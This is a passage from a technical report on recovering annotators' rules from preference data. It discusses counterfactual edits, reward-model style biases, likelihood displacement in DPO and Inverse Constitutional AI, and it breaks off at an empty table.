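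Controlling for length removes only one confound. If every response that mentions sustainability is also off topic, a regression cannot separate the two effects, and if "off topic" is not among the features, the whole effect is attributed to sustainability. The annotators' written explanations offer a partial check. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4 per cent of explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones. However, many explanations matched none of the active features, and people do not always know why they chose something.

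Switching features off is a stronger test, though it answers a different question. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) trained a small add-on that strengthens or weakens a language model's features until the model favours the chosen responses in a preference dataset. The researchers then disabled the add-on's control over one group of features at a time. In the smaller of two models, the training loss was 2.58 when the add-on controlled all the features. It rose to 2.63 without control of the features for ethics, safety and honesty, and to 5.12 without control of those for style and formatting. The pattern was weaker in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 and 3.21 respectively. Fitting these labels therefore depended mostly on style features. But a reward model had scored this version of the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that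 style decided any person's choice.

A feature's name can also overstate what the feature detects. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward worked solutions from reinforcement learning. A selected subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly. Calling these features of good reasoning would be premature, because 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward solutions were also much longer.

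To see how much such cues could explain, Nagilla and colleagues trained simple classifiers without the autoencoder. They measured how often a classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A classifier using length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was properly closed scored 70 per cent, and one using the solutions' words scored 75–83 per cent. They conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete, not how good its reasoning is.

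That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The 70 per cent figure has a margin of 20 points either way, and removing digits and answer-formatting words from the text barely affected the word-based classifier, so something besides the boxed answer also separates the groups. The labels also came from rewards, not human preferences, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. The comparison is still easy to repeat. Before calling a feature "careful about safety", a developer can check whether length, formatting or the presence of a refusal predicts the label as well. If one of them does, more pairs of the same kind may not show which feature mattered, and the developer needs new pairs in which the two features don't occur together.

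## Making pairs that differ in one feature

When two features always occur together in a dataset, somebody has to write new responses that have one without the other. The usual method is the counterfactual edit, a rewrite of a response meant to change one feature and leave the rest alone. Language models have made such edits easy to produce, but few edits change only one feature. Whoever makes the edit may also have assumed which feature matters, which the learner was supposed to discover.

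### Edits that reverse a label

The method became popular through work on text classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and positive reviews into negative ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. Another put "realistic" in quotation marks to make the praise sarcastic.

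In the original reviews, a film's genre helped to predict whether the review was positive. An edited review keeps its genre but has the opposite label, so genre stops being predictive once the two sets are combined. The researchers trained a small neural network on each set and on both:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
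| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

BERT, a larger model already trained on a lot of other text, lost less accuracy when it moved from one kind of review to the other.

These workers were given the label and had to choose what to change, so their choices are evidence about which features people think matter. But two workers editing the same review seldom made the same changes. On average, both workers altered only 25.5 per cent of the positions that either of them altered, and the share fell to 16.2 per cent for the longest reviews. An edit therefore shows one way to reverse a label, and there may be many others.

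### Removing the daily maximum

To test a suspected constraint, a developer chooses a feature of a response to change and asks people whether the result is acceptable. For example, the acceptable painkiller response from the first section has 24 words: "How much does she weigh? The packet lists a dose for each weight. Do not give her more than X mg in 24 hours." The developer wants to remove only the daily maximum (M).

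| Edit | Words | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the last sentence | 13 | The response is 11 words shorter and has no figure, no time period and no warning. |
| Replace the last sentence with "Do not give her any until you have read the packet." | 24 | The figure and the time period are gone. The parent now has an instruction to read the packet, which may state the maximum. |
| Change "24 hours" to "one dose" | 24 | The time period is gone. The response now states a limit for a single dose, and the limit is dangerously high because X is the amount for a whole day. |

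Judged by the six listed features, all three edits are perfect near misses. The second and third also keep exactly the same number of words. But whether or not annotators care about M, they might accept the second because it refers the parent to the packet and reject the third because it introduces a false limit. Correcting the figure in the third edit would remove the false limit, but then the number would have changed too.

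Using several edits helps because their side effects differ. If annotators reject all three, neither the length nor the missing figure can explain every rejection. The constraint "must mention a time period" still could, because all three edits removed "24 hours". To test this, the developer needs a fourth edit that keeps those words without giving a maximum.

### Edits to features that should matter

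Writing and judging such edits by hand is slow. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automate the whole process with a method called Crome:

1. A language model reads a question and its two responses and names five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy or completeness.
2. It rewrites the rejected response to improve it on one attribute, or the chosen response to make it worse on one attribute, while trying to leave everything else alone. The improved version beats its original, and the original beats the worsened version.
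3. The researchers attach pairs of responses to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so their differences in style should not matter.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs. The researchers keep only those on which its predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label.
5. They train the final reward model on the original pairs and the remaining new ones, about 3.5 times as many examples as they started with.

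Under the third step, for example, the acceptable painkiller response and the long, apologetic reply would appear as answers to "What is the capital of France?" and count as equally bad. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the penalty for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that gives extra points for bullets regardless of content would repeatedly incur a higher penalty.

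The researchers compared Crome with a reward model trained only on the original pairs and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs made from answers to different questions. These are the results for the largest model they trained, in the version that reads both responses and picks one:

| Test | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
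| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench (reworded or reformatted RewardBench items) | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Unseen pairs from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome did slightly worse than the others on pairs from the training source, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed its advantage. In the Bradley-Terry version, Crome led RRM on RewardBench by an average of only 2.0 points. It led by 10.9 points on safety but trailed by 3.3 points on the harder chat questions.

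Every version of Crome with some kind of tied pair outperformed the version with only improved and worsened responses. The researchers also tried two other ways of making ties. One paraphrased a response, which risks changing its content. The other rewrote the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, and this worked best on reWordBench. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. Replacing the editor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a weaker open model lowered Crome's RewardBench average to 85.2 per cent, still above RRM's.

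The results were less encouraging in a more practical test, in which a language model wrote several responses to each harmful prompt and a reward model picked the best. With two responses to choose from, the chosen response was harmful 32.2 per cent of the time using Crome and 32.8 per cent using the reward model trained on the original pairs. With 32 responses, the figures were 39.4 and 42.1 per cent. More choice therefore led to more harmful picks with both reward models, though the increase was smaller with Crome.

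For anyone trying to recover a constraint from human judgements, the main difficulty is that the language model supplies both the attribute and the label. It selects accuracy as an attribute that matters and makes a response less accurate, and that response is marked as worse in the training data without an annotator confirming the label. The second step of the inference, working out which difference caused the label, is therefore replaced by an assumption. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a table of causes of global warming, and the attributes that should matter include format and conciseness. That is sensible for a table, but the researchers also use format and length as standard examples of attributes that should *not* matter. Which attributes matter therefore depends on the language model's judgement about each question.

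The tied pairs also fit some constraints badly. A daily maximum is irrelevant to a question about France, so a tie is reasonable. But if one of the two responses contains a racial slur, the slur is just as unacceptable under the new question, and the tie teaches the reward model to ignore it. Crome's safety scores rose anyway, so this may seldom happen in its data, but developers who want to teach a prohibition that holds in every context should leave such pairs out.

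### Edits to features that should not matter

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite of Crome's second step. It edits features that should be irrelevant and measures how much the reward model's output changes. Simple rules edit only the chosen response, removing headings and bullets, shortening redundant text, toning down confident phrasing and deleting repetition.

Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and let m_k be its lead after the k-th of K edits. The sensitivity of the pair is

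$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]$$

The first term is the average change in the lead. The second adds a penalty, set by μ, for the share of edits that make the chosen response lose. The method then multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty by the weight

$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

Suppose the chosen response leads by 2.0 points. Removing its bullets cuts the lead to 1.9, and shortening it instead cuts the lead to 1.5. The average change is 0.3 and neither edit reverses the preference, so the pair has a weight of 0.7. If removing the bullets had left the response 0.5 points behind, the weight would have been the minimum, 0.1. The method recalculates the weights during training because the reward model's biases change. Calculating them only once, before training, gave 66.4 per cent accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench,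 compared with 69.0 per cent without weights.

With continual updating, the smaller of two reward models reached 73.1 per cent accuracy overall. Its accuracy rose from 80.5 to 88.7 per cent on safety questions and from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent on the hard items, where style is a poor guide to quality. The larger model gained less, rising from 72.2 to 74.2 per cent overall and from 90.2 to 91.3 per cent on safety. The extra scoring increased the compute needed for training by about 12 per cent.

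Liu and colleagues also tried training on the edited responses as additional winners, and the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to as low as 73.8 per cent. They conclude that such edits are better used as probes than as training data. The average may have fallen because an edit sometimes removes something valuable while the response keeps its "chosen" label.

This could also distort the weights. The method requires edited answers to mathematics and coding questions to keep all their numbers, but chat and safety answers need to share only 55 per cent of their tokens (words or pieces of words) with the original. Deleting the 11-word sentence about the daily maximum from a 60-word reply leaves about 80 per cent of the words, so the edit would pass. A good reward model would give the edited reply a much lower score, and the method would wrongly treat the drop as reliance on style and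 reduce the weight of a pair that teaches M. This should be uncommon because the rules are meant to delete only redundant text, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may occasionally remove useful information.

Unlike Crome, DynaCF needs a list of suspect features in advance. It also shows only that a reward model relies on style, not what rule the annotators followed.

### Features that cannot be changed separately

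Some side effects come from careless editing, but others are harder to avoid because the features are linked. Making a response clearer usually changes its length, and a response cannot both refuse to give a dose and give it. Srivastava and colleagues concede that irrelevant attributes get "dragged along" when the relevant ones change, so they also attach their edited pairs to unrelated questions and label them as ties. If an edit increased both clarity and length, the tied pair teaches the reward model that the extra length is worth nothing by itself.

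They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the reward model's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes. One of those conditions is that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. The proof therefore excludes the problem that the tied pairs are meant to solve, so the benchmark results are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

### Traces of the editor

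Edits can also introduce a new confound. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models asked to change one attribute often change others too, for instance by making the text more formal or removing web formatting. If the edited response always loses, as in the repair from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a reward model can learn to penalise the editor's style. In Crome, improved versions win and worsened versions lose, so changes in style common to both kinds of edit don't predict the winner. But improving and worsening a response may change its style in different ways. A simple check is to test whether a basic classifier can predict the winner of each pair from style alone.

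Human edits can also introduce unintended patterns. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined edits made for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Models for this task were already known to treat shared words as a sign that a sentence follows and negation as a sign that it does not. Crowdworkers' edits made both biases worse, in the case of negation perhaps because inserting "not" is the quickest way to reverse a sentence's meaning.

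### Edits that cover too few features

Joshi and He were mainly concerned with features that nobody edits. In one of their examples, a picture caption describes two children eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption, and a worker reverses the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed it. If all the workers edit verbs, every edited sentence has the same number as its original but the opposite label, so numbers appear irrelevant. Joshi and He prove, for a simple linear model, that editing too small a share of the relevant features can give worse results than not editing at all.

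They then tested this on real edits. Each model learned from 1,400 examples, either all unedited or half of them edited in one particular way. The table shows accuracy on different kinds of edit:

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

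Models did well on the kind of edit they had trained on but worse than a baseline trained without edits on the other kinds. But on a second dataset, of yes/no questions, training on replaced words beat the baseline on every kind of edit. Including more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size also improved accuracy on sentences from a different source.

For the painkiller rule, suppose that a developer makes hundreds of edits that remove M and none that add the adult dose (D). A version-space learner would have no evidence about D from these pairs. A reward model would be affected a little differently from Joshi and He's classifiers, because it learns from comparisons. If both responses in a pair give the adult dose, and the score is a simple sum of features, D cancels out and the pair leaves its penalty unchanged. The harm is indirect. Once the reward model heavily penalises responses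 that lack M, it already predicts the label of any natural pair in which the loser both lacks M and gives D, so it learns very little about D from that pair. Either way, the developer has to think of each feature that might matter and make edits that change it.

Even well-made edits may not be worth their cost. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers 65 cents per review, and each review took about five minutes. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited inference examples gave no advantage over a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust to deliberately difficult examples. It still supports using expert edits as test cases. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites with larger changes, which in some settings produced better sentiment classifiers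 than minimal edits by people.

These findings are evidence that the smallest edit is not always the best training example. They are weaker evidence against using near misses to find a rule, because the experiments all measured classifier accuracy, which improves with varied language. A learner that has to name the feature responsible benefits from having fewer candidates.

### How often people checked the edits

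Kaushik and colleagues inspected every edited review themselves and rejected about 2 per cent, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 of the 2,500 original reviews, they approved no edit. For the inference data, three other workers checked each label, the researchers settled any case that was not unanimous, and about 9 per cent of the data was discarded. These pass rates are good, but the checks tested only whether the new label was right, so they do not show how often an edit changed only what it had to.

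The newer methods rely on automatic checks. Crome uses prompts to a language model, the filter in its fourth step and measures such as fluency scores, while DynaCF counts shared tokens. Some evidence suggests that training can tolerate bad edits. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) compared training on a full set of automatically edited image captions with training on only the examples that human annotators had labelled correctly. Performance was about the same, and the paper concluded that human filtering was unnecessary for this purpose. A version-space learner, however, cannot tolerate wrong labels.

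### Pairs built from a written framework

Another way to control what a pair teaches is to start with written principles and have experts apply them. Sencar and colleagues did this for their dataset on Islamic ethics. Senior scholars wrote the framework, under which responses should, for example, distinguish factual claims from moral judgements and scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement. The experts sometimes started from such a distinction and wrote a question to test whether models would preserve it. Every response also had to meet a threshold of factual accuracy, which makes accuracy a constraint in this report's sense.

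The resulting pairs reliably identify the unacceptable response, but most are probably far from near misses. Experts could write the accepted response from scratch, adapt outside sources, or revise a model's answer. They usually started from scratch when the model's answer had fundamental faults, which is when a close pair would have been most informative. Some revised answers may be close to a rejected one, but the published counts do not list them separately. Each prompt also has 2.4 pairs on average, nearly always with the same accepted response, so even a light revision of one rejected answer would not closely match the others.

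Besides authorship, a learner could separate the accepted responses from the rejected ones partly by polish. After the experts had finished, a language model corrected the grammar, formatting and style of the accepted responses, whereas the rejected ones were model outputs taken from the interaction logs. In 487 pairs, models wrote both responses, which avoids the difference in authorship, but the responses still differ in many other ways.

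Expert judges preferred the model trained on both the experts' demonstrations and the preference pairs in 28.0 per cent of comparisons, and the model trained only on the demonstrations in 20.9 per cent. The rest were ties or joint failures, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is weak evidence about whether the pairs were too loose, because they made up less than 3 per cent of all the preference data in that training run, and both models had already learned much of the same material from the demonstrations.

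Experts could make closer pairs by correcting only the passage that made a response unacceptable, as some developers do when they train models directly on minimally revised responses. This suits some of the framework's requirements better than others. An expert can fix a false statement about consensus in one sentence, but a response that adopts the wrong framing throughout may need a complete rewrite, again leaving the learner to compare two texts that differ in almost everything.

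## Training a model directly on close pairs

Developers who train on minimally revised responses usually don't write down a rule. They adjust the assistant until it favours the chosen response in each pair over the rejected one, and hope it learns the constraint. With the usual training method, close pairs can make the chosen response less likely, even though they should suit this approach because they contain little besides the constraint for the model to learn.

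### What the loss rewards

The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It skips the reward model and uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to responses. The language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response.

Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before training. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

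$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry penalty from the first section, with β log(π/π_ref) as each response's score. A response has a positive score if training has made it more likely than it was under the frozen copy, π_ref. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

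Only the gap between the two scores affects the loss. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and doesn't change that of the rejected one, the term in square brackets equals log 2. If training halves the chosen response's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a quarter, the term is again log 2. The loss is the same in both cases, even though in the second case the model has become less likely to give the acceptable response.

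### Why similar responses move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when this happens. Let g⁺ be the change to the model's weights that would most quickly make the chosen response more likely, and g⁻ the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ and away from g⁻, so the two log-probabilities change by approximately

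$$\Delta^+ = C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\right), \qquad \Delta^- = C\left(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

where C is positive. The product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the same change of weights would make both responses more likely. Suppose that ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the product is 5. The chosen response then falls by C and the rejected one by 4C, so the gap grows while both become less likely. If the 4 and the 9 trade places, both become more likely. For a prohibition that may be worse, because the model is now more likely to give the forbidden response.

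Text shared by the two responses increases the inner product of their log-probability gradients. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the correct one. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the probability of the correct response fell, and it fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

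Their analysis of pairs that differ in one token explains why. DPO doesn't change the probability of the tokens before the difference. It raises the probability of the correct token but lowers the probability of the tokens after it. This assumes that the model already assigns the shared ending a higher probability after the correct token than after the wrong one. Pairs that differ by a small edit in the middle of a long response are therefore risky to train on, because so much identical text follows the edit.

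### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. This is harmless if the probability shifts to rewordings of the chosen response, but they call it catastrophic if it shifts to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

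In one of their cases, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" makes it answer "Yes". An invented example with three words shows how. Place "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2 on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Suppose that training can change only one number inside the model. Raising that number by 1 multiplies each word's probability by e to the power of its position, and the model then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. DPO raises the number because "No" is higher on the scale than "Never", but this favours "Yes" over both, since "Yes" is the highest.

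| Word | Position | Probability before | Multiplied by | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −3 | 15% | 0.05 | 2% |
| No | −2 | 80% | 0.14 | 22% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 7.39 | 76% |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 14 times as likely as "Never", up from about 5 times. But "Never" is mainly a more emphatic "No", and moving away from emphatic disagreement also means moving towards "Yes".

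Real models have many such numbers, and training also changes the words' positions, but Razin and colleagues observed the same effect. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to as low as 1 per cent, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98 to 39 per cent, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" also lowered the probability of "Yes", from 99 to 3 per cent, but that probability shifted to variants such as "yes".

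Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response gains probability when both responses are a single token. This doesn't contradict these results, because their proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer, and the damage in the three-word example comes from a change further inside the model.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested the effect on safety training. They used two models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to generate two responses each to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test set. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

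After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on unseen prompts. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The models learned to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" over "Never", and the probability that refusals lost went to answers that complied.

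To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text read so far at each token. If S⁺ is the sum of these lists over the chosen response and S⁻ the sum over the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S^+\!\cdot S^- - \|S^+\|^2$$

A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen response's probability. They used a length-adjusted version of the score and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on those pairs prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the chosen response's probability also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

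Most of the pairs that the filter removed had two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against training on these pairs than against training on near misses.

Near misses may still be vulnerable. One of the two in the painkiller table drops the final sentence (the daily maximum), so its S⁻ is S⁺ with some terms removed. The other adds a sentence (the adult dose), so its S⁻ is S⁺ plus some extra terms. Products of hidden embeddings are nearly always positive in practice (over 99 per cent for Llama-3-8B on one dataset), so the unadjusted score is probably negative for the first pair and positive for the second. The score therefore predicts more displacement from teaching that the adult dose is forbidden than from teaching that the maximum is required. This prediction comes from the formula, not from an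 experiment.

### Edit distance as a warning sign

Pal and colleagues suggested earlier in 2024 that displacement occurs when the two responses are only a few edits apart. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, by training on groups of 512 pairs that varied in how similar the two responses were. Ranking the pairs by CHES matched the severity of displacement exactly. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group ranked this way.

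This shows that edit distance is a poor way to sort ordinary pairs, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate edits. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a sample of UltraFeedback pairs shared only 18 per cent of their tokens on average, so few can have been close to minimal edits. The sentiment experiment did use minimal edits, and its correct responses lost probability whenever shared text followed the difference.

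### Evidence that close pairs help

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue for training on close pairs. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), takes an answer from the model being trained and has a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revise it slightly to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. They made pairs for 32,000 prompts and used them to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

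For comparison, they made two other sets from the same prompts. In one, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two Llama answers. In the other, GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch, which was always preferred to Llama's.

They also replaced the DPO loss with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that specify what should happen to each response separately. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the two DPO scores, the APO-zero loss is

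$$-\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$$

Lowering the chosen response's score now makes that response's term worse, whatever happens to the rejected response. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on two sets of questions from the benchmark MixEval-Hard.

| Pairs | DPO, first set | APO-zero, first set | DPO, second set | APO-zero, second set |
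|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | −1.68 | +2.93 | +2.77 | +4.39 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | +0.56 | +0.02 | +2.71 | +2.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo answer beats Llama's | −6.94 | −2.72 | −4.40 | −12.02 |

The CLAIR pairs gave the best results with APO-zero, but with DPO they did no better than judged pairs on one set of questions and worse on the other. The best checkpoint gained 7.65 points, though the researchers picked it by its benchmark score. A different APO loss, which is designed to lower the chosen response's probability, made the model trained on CLAIR pairs worse on both sets of questions. In the DPO runs, the chosen responses' scores rose at first and then fell. These results fit the view that close pairs are useful as long as the loss keeps the chosen response's probability from falling.

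The CLAIR results are weaker evidence about near misses. CLAIR pairs share only 43 per cent of their tokens on average, compared with 39 per cent for the judged pairs, and each revision is meant to improve three qualities at once. The benchmark also tests knowledge and reasoning, not obedience to a constraint.

### When a small difference is useful

The results of the refusal and CLAIR experiments conflict less than they seem to. Both experiments use pairs of similar responses, but a CLAIR revision is usually better than the original. Two refusals are almost equally good, so most of the differences between them are irrelevant to quality.

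Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure this by dividing the wanted difference between two responses by their total difference:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here r_Δ is how much higher a reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one, e_Δ is the edit distance between them, and p_Δ is the difference between their log-probabilities before training. If both responses get the same score, the ratio is zero however close they are. Across models trained on different datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on a chat benchmark, compared with 0.43 for r_Δ alone. Its weakness is that it relies on the reward model's scores to measure which differences are wanted, so it also rises when the chosen response scores higher because of bullet points or jargon.

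*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that pairs with small differences in reward trained models poorly, although none of its models ended up worse than before DPO. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where DPO has improved models many times.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that contrast helps mainly because pairs with more contrast tend to have better chosen responses. They find that improving the chosen responses consistently improves DPO, while changing the rejected ones matters little. This doesn't explain the CLAIR results. Simply imitating GPT-4-turbo's own answers improved Llama more than imitating its revisions did, so the answers were at least as good as examples. Yet using those answers as the chosen responses in DPO or APO-zero made the model worse.

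Their theory also implies that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, but the rise in the probability of "Yes" contradicts this. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that training on one pair changes the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, and suggests that this may cause displacement.

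### Protecting the chosen response

Recent work mostly tries to change the loss to prevent displacement, in which training lowers the chosen response's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) identifies losses that resist displacement by design. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a term that rewards the chosen response's probability largely stopped it from falling, but the paper did not test whether it would have fallen without the term.

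The most relevant test is *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), because its pairs are near misses. The models extract structured records from text, and each rejected output is the correct output with one plausible error, such as a wrong label. Most of the tokens are identical punctuation and field names, and DPO uses part of each update on those. On a dataset of clinical communication, plain DPO lowered 8 of 18 accuracy scores across six models. The researchers' method adds a penalty whenever the model gives a token in the correct output too low a probability. It raised the scores by 3.84 points on average, and by 5.77 points on a second dataset of scientific text. These tasks have known correct answers, so the gains may not carry over to open-ended responses.

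*GAW-PO* (2026) points out that DPO penalises every token of a rejected response alike, whether or not it caused the rejection. In the painkiller response with the adult dose, DPO would also penalise the harmless words around the figure. *GAW-PO* reduces the penalty on tokens where it seems to interfere with preferred behaviour. This distributes the penalty more sensibly, but a low weight on a token doesn't show that annotators thought it irrelevant.

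### What the trained model shows about the constraint

DPO produces new weights, and nobody can read a constraint from them. A developer can still use the trained model to compare rules already proposed. For example, the first section left open whether annotators required the daily maximum or any figure in milligrams. The developer could compute the DPO score of the near miss with and without "Each tablet contains Z mg." A much higher score with that sentence would suggest that the model had learned to favour figures. Like a reward model's score, though, the DPO score has no threshold at which a response becomes unacceptable.

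Good behaviour after training doesn't show which rule the model learned. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that models can memorise individual examples instead of the principle behind them, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that existing safety pairs often reinforce refusal as a shortcut. For example, an assistant that refuses every question about painkillers avoids giving a parent the adult dose, but it also withholds the daily maximum.

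A trained model's bad behaviour can be just as misleading about the labels. In the refusal experiment, the labels favoured the refusal whenever one response refused and the other complied, yet Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half. Anyone inferring the labelling rule from the trained model would have concluded that the rule favoured compliance.

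## Extracting a list of principles from a preference dataset

A developer who wants to know what rule the annotators followed can also skip training and ask a language model to explain the labels in words. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, people write a constitution (a list of natural-language principles) and a language model judges responses by it. The inverse problem is to infer the constitution from the judgements.

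### Five steps from pairs to principles

Let p_o be the labels in the dataset, and let p_M(c) be the labels that a language model M gives when its prompt contains the constitution c. The problem is to find

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match, and n is the largest number of principles allowed, usually five. The algorithm works as follows:

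1. **Propose.** A language model sees one pair with its label and suggests short rules that might explain the choice, each beginning "Select the response that". It does this twice per pair, once with a prompt that asks for bad traits, because a single prompt seldom produced rules about both good and bad traits.
2. **Cluster.** A standard algorithm groups the rules whose embeddings are similar.
3. **Keep one per cluster.** The program picks a rule at random from each group.
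4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and records whether the rule favours the chosen response, favours the rejected one, or does not apply.
5. **Filter.** The program discards rules that don't help to reproduce the labels and rules that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the others by the number of pairs they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

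Most of the inference from a preference pair to a rule happens in a single guess at the proposal step. Testing that guess on the other pairs can rule out a confound specific to the original pair, but not one that predicts the labels throughout the dataset.

### How well the principles reproduce the labels

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on three synthetic datasets, each with 30 pairs built from three known rules. The first used arbitrary tastes, such as preferring cats to dogs. The second used ordinary standards, such as preferring true answers to false ones, and the third used the second's pairs with the labels reversed. They then used AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests with human labels, extracting principles from 65 pairs and testing them on 65 others. The table shows agreement with the labels.

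| Data | Judge | No constitution | Extracted constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
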